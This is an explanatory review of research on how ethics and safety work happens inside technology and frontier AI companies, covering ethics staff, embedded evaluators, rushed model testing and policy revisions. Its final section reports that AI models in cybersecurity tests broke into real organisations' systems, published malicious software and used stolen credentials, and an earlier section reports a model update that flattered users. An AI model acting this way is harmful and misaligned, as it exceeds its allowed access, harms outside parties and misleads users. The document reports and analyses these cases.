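In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners", their term for people responsible for ethics across a technology company. The researchers interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties, and the others had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, which included meetings of ethics owners.

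Public scandals had created most of these jobs. Ethics owners were supposed to bring outside criticism into the company, but only in ways the company would accept. Metcalf and colleagues found that three common beliefs limited what ethics owners could do. People believed that the industry's talented staff could handle any problem, including ethical ones, that every problem had a technical solution, and that the market set the limits, so an ethics process must not cost the company too much. A senior research leader said that if people saw a process as a useless roadblock, they "literally won't do it, because they don't have to". The Danish medical-device developers also disliked much of their paperwork, but they needed it to satisfy a regulator.

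Ethics owners tended to use checklists and bias-testing software, which were familiar to engineers and helped to get them involved. But Metcalf and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give the illusion that ethics "has been done".

The researchers also compare the companies' procedures to the normalization of deviance at NASA. A company that treats ethics as a business risk decides how much legal, financial or reputational damage it can accept, and may get used to causing harm that stays within those limits. NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were unacceptable, such as the loss of a crew, whereas the technology companies had not defined any. The comparison is plausible as a warning, but to show that this had happened, the researchers would have needed to follow a company's decisions over several years, as Vaughan did with the booster records.

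Companies also copied one another's responses to scandals but rarely discussed products they had decided not to launch, so an ethics owner could learn a lot about other companies' public failures but very little about how anyone had prevented one. Car companies similarly limited what others could learn about preventing crashes by keeping their crash data to themselves.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

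*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours spent at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money. The staff had to ask them for things like a new dataset or time to check whether a model treated different groups fairly. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change might delay the launch. One former ethics worker said that no vice president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of a launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design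 stage and could still influence its direction.

Companies judged employees by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethics staff to produce numbers too. An intern called James (a pseudonym) worked at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some of the activity on the company's platform. To persuade managers, the team had to show that the platform caused real-world harm and that doing nothing would cost the company more than the lost activity. James never saw evidence that strong. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand when they had to prove that the boosters were not ready to fly.

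Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, but there was often no agreed answer. A fixed target would make it easier to hold a team to account, but the team might meet it by removing the difficult cases, as Max did to improve the loan model at DeepNetwork.

James had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Such changes were especially hard on ethics staff, who had little formal authority and depended on knowing the right people. One of them made a point of finding out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. A reorganisation could make that knowledge useless. Frontier AI companies have gone further and dissolved some of their safety teams.

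Some managers had not heard of these specialists or saw no need to consult them. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams, and only one of the six who replied had heard of one at their own company. In another interview, a director saw no need to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

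Where no procedure required anyone to raise a problem, employees had to do it at their own risk. Dave, who had started the ethics work at a previous employer, left partly because he expected to become the whistleblower, without any protection, if something went wrong close to a launch. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups and had experienced discrimination themselves. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as an example of what could happen to them.

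The interviews mostly reflect the views of ethics staff. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and product managers might have described some of the same advice as late or impractical. The people who refused to take part may have been more frightened or more content than those who agreed.

### Engineers who object

Many software engineers work at companies with no ethics team. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

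Engineers' options depended heavily on how much of the company's business they were questioning. The table gives an example of each kind of concern.

| What the engineer questioned | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A safety simulation for construction cranes seemed wrong | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit |
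| A product | A telecoms device might serve government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because it was already in use, and worked less |
| The whole business | The company made payday loans | The engineer thought an objection would amount to asking the founders to close |

The crane company was already nervous after several serious accidents, so it wanted to hear about the problem the engineer had found. The insurance problem was also small and technical. The engineer suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. But the client did not care, and the engineer had no way to insist.

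Some engineers got projects changed by giving a reason other than their ethical concern. One researcher worried that software for identifying faces would help surveillance, and persuaded managers to switch to checking whether two photographs showed the same person by arguing that the team was too small for the original project. The switch may have reduced the harm, but the managers did not have to accept the ethical objection, so the researcher's success would not necessarily have helped the next person who raised one.

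Open refusal sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software thought that a rushed update would endanger patients and told a manager to "write me up or fire me", and management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others resisted secretly, including an engineer who was asked to build a system for getting around spam filters and deliberately built it badly. By Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition, this was sabotage rather than a workaround, because the engineer did not share the employer's goal. In safety-critical software, secret resistance could be dangerous because colleagues would not know about the faults.

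Resigning had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after an engineer left, while another company hired a replacement. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to risk resigning. Those on a US work visa tied to their employer might have to leave the country if they did not quickly find another job.

Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to notice ethical problems is of limited use if the engineers cannot get those problems fixed. Their examples support this, but the survey cannot measure how often objections fail because people chose whether to answer it. Only one interviewee was working for one of the largest technology companies at the time.

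### Can paperwork build influence?

A defender of safety work could reply that forms and meetings give specialists the influence they need later. Rae and Provan partly agree, arguing that a company has to convince regulators and others that it is doing enough about safety, or it could not carry on its main business. Safety work can therefore be necessary even when it prevents no injuries.

The best evidence about influence comes from *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), an ethnography of safety specialists at an American university. Over two years, Huising collected data on 71 laboratories where health physicists oversaw radioactive materials and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. Both groups had formal authority over the researchers.

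At one university, the health physicists did menial work with contaminated materials themselves. This regularly took them into the laboratories, where they got to know the researchers and learned when to be flexible and when to be strict. The biosafety officers outsourced such chores and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. When the university reorganised its safety system, researchers complained to managers about the biosafety officers but not about the health physicists. The biosafety officers eventually lost control of their area of work.

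Huising's study supports the reply only in part. Routine chores built influence, but annual inspections and training did not, although they look more like what people usually mean by safety work. The study measured cooperation rather than injuries, and researchers may have been more willing to take advice about radiation than about biological materials. Still, the engineers who revised procedures at the American nuclear plant A1 had a similar advantage, because they worked in the foremen's offices during shutdowns.

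Forms can also help if they bring in someone with the power to act. The ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had mixed feelings about checklists, but said that one could alert expert reviewers, who could then discuss the product with the team. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product. Such a form can affect the product, provided that the committee sometimes refuses approval.

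### More recent evidence

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners over six years, including some ethnographies. It finds meaningful progress, but also limited training, uneven support from organisations and a lack of measures suited to daily work. The ethics staff's main complaint in 2023 was also uneven support, so that problem has lasted. Because the review combines six years of research, it is weaker evidence of how much conditions have changed since 2023.

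Developers outside specialist teams also have misgivings. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, described in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Those who felt regret did not necessarily object, and some may have recognised the problem only after the product was in use.

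## What outsiders have been able to see inside frontier AI companies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent ethnography of engineers at a frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, based on months of observation like Perlow's or Passi's. Someone may be working on one, or a confidentiality agreement may be preventing publication.

Outsiders have instead studied the community around these companies, interviewed some of their researchers and visited for a few days. Since August 2026, evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to a similar but narrower arrangement.

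### Forums, interviews and short visits

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider community of people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Some of these people work at frontier companies, so the study helps explain which dangers those employees take seriously. But the researchers did not observe company teams, and forum posts are poor evidence of which tests people run before a deadline.

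For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Two earlier interview studies on the same subject had eight and five participants.

The interviews were mainly about whether AI would take over AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how to govern them, but they also reveal a little about life inside the companies. The frontier researchers said that they regularly discussed the risks of such systems at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One was impressed that the leaders "talk openly about them". The interviewers could not compare these accounts with what happened in meetings. Only about one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to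 talk, and those who did may have been unusually comfortable discussing the subject.

Anthropic studied its own staff in August 2025 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed records of how employees used Claude Code, its programming assistant. Just over half of the survey responses came from people who saw a notice on the company's messaging system. The rest came from direct requests to 207 people, 31% of whom replied.

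The usage records are the strongest part of this study because they show what people did, although outsiders cannot check them. The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledged that its employees might have been too positive about its product. The survey covered productivity and changes in people's jobs, so it provides little evidence about skipped reviews.

Journalists can ask about subjects that a company would not choose. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for *MIT Technology Review* and interviewed nearly three dozen employees, former employees and others. A three-day visit is long enough to notice how secretive an office is, but too short to see a team's standards change. Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025), draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff. Former employees can describe disputes that their employer would rather keep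 private, but they may have left because of those disputes.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would therefore see this information and publish their conclusions.

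According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR evaluators desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

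METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also read employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

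METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports METR's conclusion.

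An earlier arrangement gave METR less independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. When METR later had deeper access, it learned much more but had to leave out much of what it learned. A company that shows evaluators very little may have nothing to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

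### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Each has its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts |
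| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask the assessors to delay publication.

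Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working on a problem. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

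Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gap could become serious if companies keep models capable of AI research to themselves, as half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected.

For an ethnographer, the rules about talking to employees are the most restrictive. OpenAI has approved a list of people who may speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read employees' messages on the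 company's Slack.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because one employee may be mistaken about what another team does. But it is most likely to exclude evidence about workarounds and tacit knowledge, which leave few records. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that colleagues have stopped reading a certain alert, Apollo cannot publish this unless someone wrote it down or OpenAI confirms it.

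OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

### Examining models and watching people

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself, which gives evaluators good reason to care about how people work. Its examples are whether a company monitors every use of its models and how it responds when one behaves badly.

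Evaluators usually start from a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state why it believes its models are safe, and that evaluators try to verify or refute each statement. This keeps the work focused and makes it harder for a company to answer criticism with vague assurances. It works less well for problems that nobody has thought to make a claim about. Fieldwork can reveal such problems. The ethnographer Both had not planned to study unexplained braking, but was riding in the car when it happened and saw the Berlin crew dismiss it.

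Evaluators also have advantages over ethnographers. They can test a model themselves and read records of thousands of its runs, whereas a fieldworker sees only a few people at a time. Someone without evaluators' technical training might watch a team review test results for months without noticing that the test was bad. Evaluators can also publish within weeks or months.

The two kinds of researcher treat confidentiality differently. Dittrich and colleagues want engineers to check a text before management does. At OpenAI, if an employee is not on the approved list, the company will know about their conversation with a researcher before it really begins, so people with something awkward to report may decide not to talk.

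Friendships with employees can create a more harmful conflict of interest for evaluators than for ethnographers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Perrow had made a similar complaint about the researchers on the aircraft carriers. Ethnographers often depend on such ties too, but they do not usually tell the public whether a product is safe, as evaluators do.

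METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and its report increased public concern about how fast the company was moving. This is some evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic sells AI and may not mind a finding that its models are improving twice as fast.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have limited power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The TÜV inspectors in Berlin had more power because the team needed a permit to drive on public roads.

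### Obstacles to fieldwork

Lack of access may not be the only reason this ethnography is missing. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, asking about all research that collects data directly from people, including fieldwork. Most of the discussion concerned people affected by AI rather than the engineers who build it, but many of the same obstacles would apply to studying engineers.

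Respondents rated the impact of lack of time at 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of funding at 2.3, and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. One interviewee said that a field study might take ten times as long and still be smaller. Another said computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper, and a third had given up a study of people that would have cost about $300,000. That study involved neuroscience, so an ethnography might cost much less, but a year of fieldwork still requires a year's salary.

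Training and reputation matter too. Technical researchers valued research on people less than social scientists did, and some interviewees had supervisors who discouraged it. Respondents still wanted to do more field research than they did. Most worked at universities, where a doctoral student who spent a year waiting for a company's permission could end up with nothing to publish.

The survey did not cover how often companies had turned researchers away, and companies have little reason to publish their refusals. It is therefore hard to tell whether frontier companies have rejected many ethnographers or few have applied. Some researchers may not apply because they expect a refusal.

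A company would have good reason to be cautious, because anyone who sat with a training team would overhear the kind of technical detail that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A pseudonym would give little protection. Passi and Jackson could conceal the identity of the company they studied by calling it DeepNetwork, because many large American companies sell things online, but there are so few frontier AI companies that readers could probably guess which one a study described.

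Ethnography is also slow compared with AI development. Both's book came out more than four years after the last visit to the Berlin team. Bot Mutiny reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. An ethnography that took as long as Both's would describe tools that were no longer used. Its explanations could still be useful. Bourrier's account of why crews followed the rules, for example, does not depend on the equipment they were repairing.

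One easier option would be to add a fieldworker to an evaluation team. Anthropic has already given METR desks and let it interview staff, so a fieldworker joining METR there would not have to negotiate all their access from the beginning. At OpenAI, the fieldworker would first need permission to talk to people not on the approved list, and to publish what they said without asking the company to confirm it.

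## Workarounds, unwritten judgement and deadlines in frontier AI companies

Without long fieldwork, most evidence about how engineers work at frontier AI companies comes from employees who talked to journalists, people who left, and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. This evidence overrepresents problems, because people rarely publish accounts of ordinary weeks when the tests finished on time. It also covers OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Google DeepMind.

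A case strongly matches what fieldworkers found in other trades if there was a stated rule or plan, someone has documented a departure from it, working conditions caused the departure, and somebody who was there described it. The match is partial if some of these conditions are missing or in dispute, and unknown if there is too little evidence of a departure to judge.

### One week to test GPT-4o

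In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. It then wrote a testing protocol, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to use it. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* (reprinted by the Sun Journal) reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The account came from three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

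OpenAI let a member of its preparedness team reply anonymously. This person said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing was "squeezed". The team was rethinking its approach, the person said. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

The team member also said that the team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. In April it had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback made it easier to act on a bad result, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date, whereas Thiokol's engineers could only ask NASA for a delay. But somebody still had to recognise a bad result,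 and the team had warned the advisers who reviewed its findings that they would have little time.

This case closely fits the pattern of schedule pressure. The critics and the company agree that the protocol was new and that testers had one week because of the launch date. They disagree about whether the haste made the tests worse, and nobody has named a test that the team dropped. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

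### Months or days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

News reports exaggerated the change by contrasting these few days with six months for GPT-4. Those six months covered safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements to the model, as Field and colleagues note, so testing took only part of that time. OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests faster. Nobody has published how long the testers thought they needed.

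The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two narrower complaints that are easier to assess. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help a determined attacker with something like a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training is complete, and a former technical employee called this bad practice. The company answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, that no common standard required the special training, and that it documented its methods openly.

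The match is partial. OpenAI had made a commitment, and several insiders said it had departed from it because of competition. But the insiders were anonymous, and OpenAI did not accept that it had tested too little. It also revised the Preparedness Framework that month. Until then it had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Some experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while the changes worried others.

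OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, saying it was strengthening its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and a US senator had just written to both companies to demand information. The delay shows that a serious, public problem can lead OpenAI to postpone a launch, but it is weaker evidence that doubts known only to a few testers would do the same.

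### Two accounts from former employees

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. As a senior manager, he was well placed to know, but he did not mention a particular test or deadline.

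Leike had run the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. The company had created the team in July 2023 to prevent disasters from much more capable future AI. Sutskever resigned the same month as Leike, and OpenAI moved the team's work into other parts of the company. Safety specialists may have more influence when they work among the engineers, as the health physicists did in the university laboratories Huising studied. But when their team is broken up, they lose a senior manager whose main job is to argue for their time and resources. It is not publicly known which effect was larger at OpenAI.

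Those who remained did not always know who was responsible for what, and staff who do not know the rules cannot notice when someone breaks them. In 2025 a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, joined OpenAI the month Leike left and stayed for about a year. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he writes that safety is "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics. He saw many people working on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and fewer on theoretical ones such as AI systems that seek power. Most of this work was never published.

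The two accounts are compatible because Leike's team worked on the kind of risk that French-Owen saw getting less attention. Neither man was a neutral observer, since Leike left after a long dispute and French-Owen had no quarrel with the company and thanked many former colleagues by name.

French-Owen also describes the launch of Codex, a tool that writes code on its own, which a team of about 17 people built in seven weeks. He usually worked until 11 or midnight, returned at seven the next morning, and worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five people stayed until four in the morning to get the software running. He calls the experience one of the highlights of his career, much as Clancey's Mars scientists loved their exhausting mission. He does not say whether anyone shortened or skipped a safety check, so the effect of this deadline on safety is unknown.

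### Testers who felt that something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

OpenAI scores a model's answers during training, and for this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked like an improvement on their own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

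Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests and let a small number of users try the new model. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks". They knew the company's written principles for model behavior, but OpenAI says the checks also involved "judgment and taste".

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and users liked the model, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and had not been asked to check for flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

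Much like Boisjoly in the Challenger teleconference, the testers had noticed a real problem but couldn't say exactly what it was. OpenAI's mistake was much easier to reverse. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In the meantime, people may have followed bad advice about their health or relationships.

OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own experts is credible, because the company had little to gain from making it. The case only partly matches earlier findings on tacit knowledge. The launch broke no rule, since OpenAI's process did not yet treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a release. OpenAI does not say whether a deadline influenced the decision, and the public knows the testers' views only from the company's account.

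It would also help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about every second release, their doubts about this one would be much weaker evidence of a problem, and a rule to stop whenever they felt uneasy would block half of all releases.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics are good. The tests turn one piece of tacit knowledge into a written check. The promise to block launches matters more for problems that nobody has a test for yet, but it will be hard to keep when users like the new model and only a few employees object.

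### Keeping a training run going

Training a large model also takes judgement, and Meta once published an unusually full record of it. Its engineers trained OPT-175B, a language model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, between November 2021 and January 2022. They released their logbook, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main events. Models have advanced so much since then that the record is now of historical interest.

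The run used 992 specialised chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. Training also became unstable at times, when the model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose sharply instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model.

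The team had planned in advance how the learning rate would rise and fall, but had to change it repeatedly during the run. When training failed, they also had to decide how far back to restart it. After several failures, they noticed that two internal measurements tended to go wrong at about the same time as the loss, and they began choosing restart points where both looked healthy. Other attempts failed. For example, they switched to a simpler training method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

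Collins's laser builders had also learned which details mattered by getting a machine to work. Meta's engineers wrote down much of what they learned, so another team could start from their list of symptoms and remedies. The comparison is partial, because a published log omits whatever its writers did not think to record. Nobody's safety depended on the Meta engineers' decisions, but they are relevant because engineers who change a training run partway through could also change how the finished model behaves, and a reviewer who has only the original plan would not know.

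A newer concern about tacit knowledge comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, in which some engineers worried that they would lose the skills they needed to check Claude's work if it wrote most of their code. Anthropic called this a "paradox of supervision". Some engineers solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. Michael, the safety driver in Berlin, had similarly reminded himself that every drive was a trial. Anthropic did not test the engineers' skills, so it is unknown whether they have become worse at finding mistakes.

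### Anthropic and its own safety rules

The clearest workaround in French-Owen's account of OpenAI involved company merchandise. So many employees wanted it that the online shop crashed, and somebody circulated instructions for sending orders directly to the shop's computers. People are less likely to publish workarounds that affect safety, and the closest equivalent is a company's admission that it departed from its own rules.

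In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when it would test its models for dangerous abilities and what protections it would need before going further. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, which it still lists on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026).

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic did | What Anthropic did next |
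|---|---|---|
| A round of tests every three months | Finished a round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Particular tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own | Used different tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | Left out some basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts | Began keeping track of such gaps |
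| A safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale | Relied on rough predictions in one subject | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Three days is a short delay, and the company says its staff used the time to improve the tests. It extended the interval between tests so that staff would not have to rush, which is what OpenAI's testers had wanted. But with a longer interval, a model can improve for longer before anyone tests it.

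The late tests would be a workaround if the staff had knowingly missed the deadline to test the model properly. Anthropic says that the delay improved the tests but does not say that this was the reason for the delay, so the match is only partial. Crews at the American nuclear plants got a procedure changed before they departed from it, whereas Anthropic changed its rule afterwards and did not need an outside regulator to agree.

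In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3, a stricter level of protection for its most capable models. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, and called this a minor revision. A requirement that a company relaxes just as it takes effect is a weak safeguard, even if the change is sensible, because outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was wrong or just hard to meet.

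The original policy had also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on public goals than on hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections alone. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

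These revisions went through an official route, so they were not workarounds. According to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the chief executive and a responsible officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. As at NASA, a series of properly approved steps can still move a limit a long way. Anthropic publishes the old versions, so outsiders can at least measure how far its limits have moved. It is unknown whether its engineers would have broken the old rules if the company had kept them.

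### Tests with an open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of these incidents, and the company later found a fourth.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

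Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests, and nobody monitored the tests live. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching it would have had plenty of time to step in. The first incident was in January, but staff did not notice any of the incidents until OpenAI reported a similar break-in on 21 July and Anthropic searched its own records.

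Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January incident.

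Anthropic's engineers believed the connection was closed, so their part was an error rather than a workaround. It is closer to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since two organisations divided the work and neither had the full picture. The models' behaviour resembles a workaround because they pursued their assigned goal by a route nobody had intended, but it is not evidence about the engineers' habits.

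Anthropic at first described the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually attacked anyway. The researchers concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, and admitted that they should not have relied only on what the models wrote.

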